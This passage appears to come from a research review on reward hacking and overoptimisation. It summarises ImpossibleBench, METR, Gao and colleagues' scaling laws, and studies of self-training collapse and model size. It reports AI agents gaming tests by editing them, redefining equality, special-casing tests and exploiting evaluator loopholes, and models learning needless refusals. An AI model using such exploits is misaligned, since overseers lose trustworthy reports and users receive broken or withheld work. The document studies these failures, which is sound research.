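No other study appears to have varied action resolution, control frequency (how often an agent can act) or sensor noise under a deliberately faulty reward. Researchers have studied control frequency, but to find out how well agents learn the reward they train on. Control frequency differs from action resolution, since a car could choose very precise accelerations once a second or coarse ones a hundred times a second.

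*Learning to Locomote* (2020) varied control frequency in simulated walking and running tasks by making the agent repeat each action for a set number of steps. Acting too often or too rarely usually harmed learning, although one of the simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, was not very sensitive to the frequency. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a higher frequency gives the agent more policies to choose from, but makes the effect of each action so small that the agent needs more data to tell good actions from bad ones.

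Finer control therefore makes better policies available but doesn't ensure that training finds them. If the same is true of action resolution, the proxy reward in the traffic experiment could have stayed flat because a harder learning problem offset the benefit of a wider choice of policies.

Robotics offers a looser comparison. Engineers often develop a robot's controller in a simulator, whose score is a proxy for performance on the physical machine. *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics* compares two controllers evolved for a swarm of small flying vehicles that had to form an asymmetric triangle. One used more abstract inputs and commands, with other software processing the sensor readings and carrying out the detailed movements. Both controllers succeeded in simulation, but only the more abstract one worked on the real vehicles.

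Noise in the simulated sensors and motors can also help. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* reports studies in which controllers worked best when the simulator's noise matched that of the real environment, and too much noise was better than too little. A simulator with too little noise contains regularities that the real world lacks, and a controller can come to depend on them. In these cases, as in the traffic and epidemic results, controllers with direct access to detail can score well on the proxy and fail at the real task. The comparison is limited, because the flaw here is in the simulated world rather than the reward, and because abstraction involves more than coarser inputs.

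### Coding agents that can see their tests

The closest evidence from language-model agents concerns access to tests. Read access gives an agent better information about how the proxy will score its work, and edit access gives it more actions. Zhong and colleagues varied both kinds of access in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by cheating.

The benchmark draws on two existing collections of programming problems. LiveCodeBench supplied 103 difficult, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench supplied 349 tasks in which the agent must repair a fault in a real software project. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, altered the tests in one of two ways. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected answer. For example, one problem asks for a function that counts certain integers in a range, and the altered test expects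 3 when the correct count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, it added a second test with the same input but a different expected result, so the tests contradict both each other and the specification.

For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered tests that the original repair or an empty one could pass. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. By default, the agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten attempts, with feedback on any failures.

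The cheating rates on the one-off SWE-bench tasks were high, even though the instructions told the agents to stop if they found a flawed test:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 48% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 39% |

The models' ranking depends on the kind of contradiction. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%, so o3 was no longer far behind. The kind of task mattered even more. GPT-5 cheated on only 3 of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench problems (2.9%).

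These models date from 2025, but newer ones also take forbidden shortcuts. In cybersecurity evaluations by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, five models from 2026 cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Those tasks had legitimate solutions, so the rates are not comparable with those in the table.

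ImpossibleBench also differs from the simulator experiments in that Zhong and colleagues did not train the models on the proxy reward, which they describe as passing the tests. The agents' behaviour comes from earlier training and the instructions, so the experiment measures how existing models respond to a change in access. Pan and colleagues instead studied what agents learn from a faulty reward.

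### Hiding the tests or making them read-only

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests in the SWE-bench tasks, the cheating rate fell to nearly zero. This is partly because only passes counted as cheating, and an agent that can't see an arbitrary wrong answer is unlikely to produce it. Most of the few solutions that still passed seemed general enough to allow for unexpected tests. The result shows that these hacks depend on information about the tests, but it doesn't show that the agents became less willing to cheat.

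Hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original SWE-bench tasks, because tests help honest programmers too, by clarifying the specification and revealing mistakes. But some of the lost performance may have come from cheating. Zhong and colleagues examined some of the runs on the original tasks that an automated monitor had flagged, and found that most were real attempts to cheat.

Read-only tests were a compromise in which the agents could see the tests, but any changes they made to them did not count. This restored performance on the ordinary tasks and prevented cheating by editing the tests, but the agents could still cheat in other ways. An agent could write code that recognises a particular test and returns the answer needed to pass it. It could also redefine the equality operator so that a comparison always succeeds, or write a function that counts its calls and returns a different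 answer the second time.

The protection from read-only tests therefore depended on how the model usually cheated. On the conflicting tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats, so the restriction removed their main method. It was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, so more of them remained available.

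Additional actions can also reduce cheating, depending on which actions are added. Zhong and colleagues let the agents end the task and ask for human help when they found an error in it. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. More elaborate tools raised both ordinary performance and cheating on the SWE-bench tasks.

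Feedback also increased both success and cheating. When agents could submit several attempts and learn which tests had failed, their average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found similar evidence that is harder to interpret. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes its tests of an early version of o3 on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to think of doing so.

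METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder and that the model worked through different software. The detection methods also differed. On HCAST, another language model flagged suspicious runs for human review. On RE-Bench, METR's staff looked into unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacking. Reading every run turned up many failed attempts to hack that the search for high scores had missed, so some of the difference may come from how thoroughly METR looked.

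Information outside the task can also raise a score without improving the work. The US standards agency NIST reports that Scale AI caught models using internet search to find the answers to benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many of these benchmarks, reduced performance by about 15%.

When tests agree with the specification, letting a model see them seems to help more than it hurts. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had coding models add a series of features to existing software, with and without access to the human-written tests for earlier features. Visible tests raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points. The gain was about the same whether the model built on its own earlier code or on code written by people. New code must not break earlier features, and the tests probably helped the models avoid this, although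 a model could also have tailored its code to them.

The balance depends on how many tests are faulty. Suppose a team has 1,000 tasks, and visible tests let its agent complete 5% more of the tasks with sound tests but lead it to cheat on half of those with contradictory tests. If 50 tasks have contradictory tests, the agent completes about 48 more tasks and cheats on 25. If 100 do, it completes 45 more and cheats on 50.

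## How does the gap grow with training and search?

Longer training and wider search usually raise the true reward at first. Whether and how soon it later falls depends largely on the proxy's quality. Training and search are easier to study than network size, because researchers can save copies of one agent during a single training run and score each copy on both the proxy and the true reward.

### Longer training in Riverraid

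Pan and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Riverraid and measured the proxy and true rewards during training. The true reward favoured staying alive as long as possible and moving smoothly. The proxy had the same two parts but penalised jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose at first, but further training raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward.

For example, suppose the true reward is survival minus jerkiness, and the proxy is survival minus a fifth of jerkiness.

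| Stage of training | Survival | Jerkiness | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Middle | 60 | 15 | 57 | 45 |
| Late | 70 | 40 | 62 | 30 |

Learning to survive at all improves both the proxy and true rewards. Once the agent survives most of the time, the remaining gains come from frantic dodging, which the proxy hardly penalises.

In their summary of the nine proxies, Pan and colleagues report no harm from network size for a Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement. This is probably the proxy they used in the training experiment, since it is the only misweighted Atari proxy on their list. However, they describe the goal as scoring points while moving smoothly in the summary, and as staying alive while moving smoothly in the training experiment.

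If the proxy is the same, a larger network and a longer training run are not interchangeable forms of capability, because only the longer run hurt the true reward. The result for network size may also depend on when training stopped. If every network stopped training before its true reward peaked, the larger ones could look harmless because they had learned to survive sooner. If the proxies are different, we can infer little about one result from the other. In either case, the evidence on training time comes from one proxy in one game.

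### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Measuring this with people would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of written instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 were set aside for testing.
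2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices. These were the proxies.
3. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

They had also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out because their predictions were barely better than chance.

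One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a proxy with 12 million parameters picked as the set of candidates grew.

| Candidates | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
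| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy's top-scoring answer was correct with 10 candidates but was a tornado with 100. The gold score then recovered, so the scores follow a smooth curve only when averaged over many questions. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so its scores are imperfect too.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the average gold reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Then

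best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The positive constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method, so their values differ between the two formulas. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b. This is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b times that distance.

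Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Since the divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, this corresponds to about 147 candidates. The table also includes a proxy score equal to d. This is an approximation, since Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score grew roughly linearly with d but that no straight line fitted it well.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d, and illustrative proxy score | Gold reward | Shortfall |
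|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 2.05 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 2.50 |

Ten candidates already yield 83% of the largest possible gain in gold reward. Any number from about 30 to about 1,000 gives a gold reward within 5% of the peak, so designers would not need to find the exact best number. At 60,000 candidates, a third of the peak gain is lost, and at about 24 million, all of it would be lost.

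The shortfall grows all the way through, and at the peak the proxy score is already twice the gold reward.

The formula for reinforcement learning declines more gradually. At twice the peak distance, it still gives 61% of its peak gain, while the best-of-n formula gives none, whatever the values of a and b. The reinforcement-learning formula reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates (about 6 nats), then tested it on searches with up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula predicted the new results well. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because many curves can fit the same points and then diverge beyond them.

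The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails near the start of training. They tried a version with a finite slope there, but it predicted results at larger distances less accurately.

### Training steps and numbers of candidates

The formulas use KL divergence, but designers choose the number of training steps or candidates. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

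Divergence grows much more slowly with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning. Doubling the number of candidates adds less than 0.7 nats at any n, so going from 4 nats to 10 takes about 400 times as many candidates. Reinforcement learning needs only 58% more steps for the same increase, if its divergence grows with the square of the steps.

The difference arises because best-of-n always draws from the starting policy, so even the best of many candidates is something that policy might have written. But each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate.

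This is also why KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. At 10 nats, a best-of-n policy could be well past its peak while a reinforcement-learning policy is still improving. A KL limit that suits one method may be much too strict or too loose for the other.

The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap at first, so it needed a higher proxy score to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but its gold reward later reached a higher peak. By this measure, neither method is clearly better at avoiding the gap.

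### Larger reward models and more comparisons

The size of the proxy reward model had a strong effect. Gao and colleagues varied only this size, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. As the proxy grew, b fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same a for every proxy size. The size of the policy made little difference to the shortfall.

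A better proxy, meaning one with a lower b, gives more gold reward at any given amount of search. The peak is also higher and comes later, so much more search is worthwhile. In the best-of-n example, halving b from 0.25 to 0.125 doubles the peak gold reward from 1 to 2 and moves the peak from 4 nats to 16, or from 147 candidates to about 24 million.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

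Training on more comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. Gao and colleagues measured each model's loss on comparisons it had not seen, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss would resist optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through model size or through more data. They describe their evidence for this as weak. If they are right, designers could judge a proxy's robustness simply by measuring its loss before optimising against it.

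Collecting new comparisons during training should also help, because the reward model then learns about the kinds of answers that the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues worked out the effect for reinforcement learning in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the gold reward becomes

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

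The extra term, b d ln k, makes the peak k times as high and k times as far away, so with four rounds the policy could gain four times as much before its gold reward started to fall. This prediction is probably optimistic, because later rounds would have less left to improve. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expected the formula to fail once the rounds became very short.

The curves come from GPT-3 models and mostly from one set of instructions, although Gao and colleagues saw similar results when models answered questions using web pages. They warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their models could not do.

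### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues did not find as neat a rule for the amount of data as for the size of the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

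√(min{log M, K}).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. When K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. Once K is large, the policy could move further, but the comparisons don't contain enough information to determine the right direction.

The proof combines two upper limits. It assumes that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the starting policy does not depend on these rewards.

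The first limit comes from the KL divergence. A policy that picks answers without regard to their rewards gains nothing on average. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain of any policy within K nats of that policy to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. If a fraction p of answers suits any given prompt, the policy effectively chooses the best of about 2pM answers. The largest of N draws from a normal distribution grows only as the square root of log N, so the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

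Aouad and colleagues describe a way of collecting data that nearly reaches these limits. With M comparisons, it selects about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 answers. For large amounts of data, the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit, and it grows at the same rate when the comparisons contain random errors.

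If 1% of answers suit a given prompt, the second limit is 2.26σ with 600 comparisons and 4.17σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by 84%.

#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A separate language model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs of answers per prompt, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 candidate answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any number of candidates.

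They also tried exponential tilting, which keeps all the answers but gives more weight to those with higher proxy scores. It approximates what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce. In some tests, they added random errors to the comparisons, changing 33.6% of the labels in the full set.

The table shows how well four possible rules fit the results for the smallest proxy with best-of-n and no added errors. R² is the share of the variation that a rule explains, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

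| Peak gold reward grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much less decisive between log M and √(log M). For this proxy, a statistical test found no significant difference between the two, and log M fitted slightly better when the comparisons contained added errors. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better when the comparisons contained no added errors. Across all the tests, the R² for √(log M) ranged from 0.947 to 0.992.

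The design also makes it hard to say what caused the improvement. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The proxy with the least data was therefore trained on only two prompts in a single update, while the one with the most was trained on 1,000 prompts over 500 updates. More varied prompts or more updates could explain part of the gain that the rule attributes to the number of comparisons.

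#### When to stop optimising

According to Aouad and colleagues, the limit on KL divergence should scale with log(pM). A lower limit leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a higher one risks overoptimisation.

For best-of-n, this means the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, because the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1. In the example where 1% of answers suit a prompt, the two limits meet at about 34 candidates with 600 comparisons and about 16,300 candidates with 300,000 comparisons.

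Reinforcement learning could be extended much less. If KL divergence rises with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues found, then 500 times as much data would justify only about 84% more steps. This estimate combines two results that nobody has tested together, and Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. In practice designers also don't know p, so they can use the rule to estimate how the limit should change as they collect more data, but not to calculate the limit itself.

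The rule also leaves out the fall in true reward seen in Gao and colleagues' curves. Its formula levels off when K exceeds log M. The theory assumes an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected true reward based on the data, so optimising it further can't lower the true reward on average. But real reward models make confident mistakes about unfamiliar answers, so the rule is best read as a ceiling on what a given amount of data can achieve. Designers who pass the recommended limit may do worse than the ceiling suggests.

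### Proxy and held-out scores in reasoning and coding

More recent work uses reinforcement learning to improve models' mathematical reasoning and programming. The proxy is often an automatic check of the answer, and researchers can measure the true reward with problems the model did not train on.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model without correct answers. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution that agreed with the most common answer earned a reward of 1. This reward is a reasonable proxy for correctness at the start. For example, if 12 of the 32 solutions are right and the other 20 each give a different wrong answer, the most common answer is correct, and training makes it more likely.

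A model can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is right. When a model trained with this reward on about 17,400 problems, its accuracy on held-out competition problems rose for the first 400 to 600 steps, almost as fast as when it trained on correct answers. Accuracy then collapsed, and the proxy reward and KL divergence jumped at about the same time. A model that trained on correct answers kept improving gradually, so longer training was harmful only with the faulty proxy.

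After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision? (2026)* gives an example from a smaller model trained on science problems with majority-vote rewards. At step 846, its working for a chemistry problem reached the correct 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because all of the model's other attempts also answered 0.

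The decline in this case was much more sudden than in the smooth curves that Gao and colleagues measured. The proxy and the held-out score rose together for the first 400 steps, so designers watching them would have had little warning. Up to that point the faulty proxy had been useful, roughly doubling the model's original accuracy.

#### A gap that did not grow

Longer training does not always widen the gap. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 short Python problems. One group earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per problem, which accept some wrong programs. The other earned rewards for passing a set of about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained each version five times, for 400 steps per run, and published the main predictions and criteria in advance.

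In the main model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on held-out problems, the models trained on the weak tests finished 0.20 points behind the others, and Zhang could rule out a difference of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The share of rewarded programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set of tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change small enough to be due to chance. Zhang audited these programs and found that about half were wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as faults in the larger set.

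The wrong programs seem to have come from mistakes that the models already made before training. Zhang found that the untrained model's programs passed the weak tests but failed the larger set on largely the same problems where such programs later earned rewards. Correct programs and wrong ones that passed earned the same reward, so when a model produced both, the reward did not favor the wrong ones. With majority voting, by contrast, a model that gives the same answer to every problem earns more than one that tries to solve each problem but sometimes gives different answers to the same one.

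Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth in the gap. The result is convincing for one, but the experiment on the other would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time. The main model's score on held-out Python problems improved by less than three points in total, which left little room for a difference to appear. These models are also far smaller than current coding agents, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

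Search against faulty tests can level off in a similar way. Zhang cites a 2024 finding by Stroebl and colleagues that tests which accept wrong programs limit what an agent can achieve by retrying until it passes. In an invented example, 30% of an agent's attempts are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and 60% fail.

| Attempts allowed | Passes the tests | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
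| 1 | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 5 | 92% | 69% | 23 points |
| 20 | 100% | 75% | 25 points |

The gap more than doubles, but the share of correct programs never falls. More search is still worthwhile unless a wrong program is worse than having no program.

#### Better checks and different starting points

The accuracy of the automatic grader affects the gap, much as the size of the reward model did for Gao and colleagues. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* trained models on medical and scientific questions, using another language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger graders supplied the reference score. The weaker training grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 76–82% of its judgements. The reward it gave rose sharply during training, but the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. A stronger training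 grader, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, reduced this gap but did not eliminate it.

What a model learned before reinforcement learning can matter even more. In *Countdown-Code (2026)*, models solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the tests. When about 1% of the examples in an earlier stage of training contained cheating, large models cheated almost 100% of the time within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, while models trained without those examples did not.

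Training settings also affect when reward hacking begins. *SimHack (2026)* defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled outputs hack the reward. For the same starting model, the onset shifted considerably when the researchers changed the order of the training problems, the number of outputs sampled or the learning rate. Models that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. A number of steps that was safe in one training run may therefore be too many in the next, even with the same model and proxy.

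## Do larger language models exploit their training reward more?

When researchers kept the training reward fixed and varied the size of the policy, reward hacking shrank with size in some experiments, grew in others and hardly changed in the rest. A larger model is better at earning the reward by doing the task as intended, but it is also better at finding ways to exploit flaws in the reward, and the balance between the two differs from task to task.

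### Two policies and one reward model

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimising both against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. Both policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, gave similar results.

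The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less before that score peaked. It also had a lower KL divergence from its initial policy after the same number of reinforcement learning steps.

Gao and colleagues tentatively suggest that this kind of training works like Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(proxy score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. A larger policy may be a better model of how people write, but the reward reweights its answers in the same way. (Their main runs had no KL penalty, but they found that adding one had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.)

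Suppose the proxy scores a certain kind of bad answer one point above good answers, and β is 0.25. Training then multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e⁴, or about 55. If a small and a large policy both start out writing such answers 1% of the time, both end at 36%. The larger policy would end at 5% if it started at 0.1%, and at 63% if it started at 3%. On this account, size matters only if it changes how often the starting policy writes answers that the proxy overrates.

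Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues say that a closer study might find one.

### Training directly on preferences

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that don't train a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It takes pairs of answers and trains the policy to make the preferred answer more likely, relative to the starting policy, than the rejected one. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward, which for any answer is

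β × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy).

An answer that has become twice as likely has an implicit reward of 0.69β.

They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. They measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

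The smallest model did worst. With the same values of β, it moved much further from its starting policy and showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it, and showed little or none with IPO.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. A tighter limit on KL divergence made models of every size rely more on length. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity learns the simplest feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones, then applies it too widely. Length can't fully explain overoptimisation, though, because penalising length did not prevent it.

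In this experiment, the policy and its implicit reward are the same network, so a larger model has a better proxy as well as more capability. The result could therefore have the same cause as Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that larger reward models withstand more optimisation.

### Needless refusals in models that see images

The clearest decline with size comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They compared two rewards:

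- The outcome-only reward checks whether the model refused, but not whether its answer was any good.
- The answer-aware reward also gives credit for using words from a reference answer.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the responses using the image, the reference answer and a label for whether the question was risky. The hacking rate is the share of responses it classified as hacking, which included needless refusals, stock phrases and answers unrelated to the question.

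| Parameters | Hacking rate, outcome-only reward | Hacking rate, answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

The test set had 320 questions, so a difference of two or three points could be due to chance. Under the outcome-only reward, the hacking rate had almost stopped falling by 8 billion parameters. Changing the reward lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's hacking rate by 17 points, while doubling the model's size lowered it by 9.

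The reward formula suggests why larger models refused less often without need. The outcome-only reward gives 3 points for refusing a risky question and −3 for answering it. A harmless question earns 1.5 points if the model answers and −1.5 if it refuses. If the model thinks a question is risky with probability p, refusing has an expected reward of

3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5,

and answering has the opposite, 1.5 − 4.5p. Refusing therefore pays whenever p is above one third. In the training set, 36% of the questions were risky, so a model that could not tell them apart would do best by refusing everything. A model that always recognised risk would have no reason to refuse a harmless question. Larger models are probably better at recognising risk, so they have less to gain from blanket refusals.

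A model that recognises risk can still have an incentive to cheat. The outcome-only reward deducts 0.01 points per word, so a helpful 100-word answer to a harmless question loses 1 point, while a vague 10-word answer loses 0.1. This may be one reason hacking persisted at 32 billion parameters. The answer-aware reward counters this incentive by giving up to 3 points for covering the words of the reference answer.

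Yao and colleagues also compared each model's responses with those it gave before reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model's response was worse than before 54.9% of the time under the outcome-only reward and 26.4% of the time under the answer-aware reward. On the judge's ten-point scale, average quality under the outcome-only reward fell by 0.98 points for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest. Under the answer-aware reward, it rose by 0.21, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.22 points from the smallest model to the largest, with no clear trend. Some of the decline in the hacking rate may therefore reflect better behaviour before reinforcement learning, rather than greater resistance to a faulty reward.

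Under a more extreme reward, larger models did not consistently hack less. The reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other responses, so an honest answer could not score as high. As models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed at 67–68% with the training algorithm RLOO but fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with another, DAPO.

All of these models belong to one family, and so does the judge, which may share some of their faults.

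### Programming exploits that appear with size

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found the opposite trend in Qwen2.5 models trained on programming-contest problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before a test could fail, or add a configuration file that interferes with the tests. The true reward came from a complete test suite.

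The paper uses two measures. The hack rate is the share of programs that score at least 80% on the proxy but less than 10% on the complete suite. The other measure, called PRIME after the paper's title, estimates how well a model understands the difference between the two. The researchers showed each model a fixed set of programs that pass the proxy and fail the task, and asked three questions:

1. Does the program solve the task?
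2. Would a limited evaluator accept it?
3. Is there a way for it to pass the evaluator despite failing the task?

Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three answers scored at least 4.

| Parameters | PRIME score | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 0.65 |

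The paper describes a threshold-like pattern in which hacking appears only once a model has a measurable understanding of what the evaluator accepts.

### Could the threshold be an artefact?

Three model sizes are too few to tell whether there is a threshold or where it lies. From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the hack rate rose by 0.40 over about 2.2 doublings, or 0.18 per doubling. It rose by another 0.17 with the next doubling, to 14 billion, so the three points lie almost on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The PRIME score rose by 0.23 per doubling and then by 0.16, which also fits a gradual increase that slows near the top of the scale.

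The PRIME score can exaggerate a gradual change because a model must do well on three questions at once. If the three grades were independent, a score of 0.10 would mean that the model passed each question 46% of the time, and a score of 0.62 would mean 85%. The pass rate for each question would less than double while the combined score rose sixfold. The grades are actually correlated, so the effect is weaker. The cut-off at 4 also hides any improvement below it, such as from 1 to 3. Because the model has to explain its answers, a small model could also score badly by explaining poorly.

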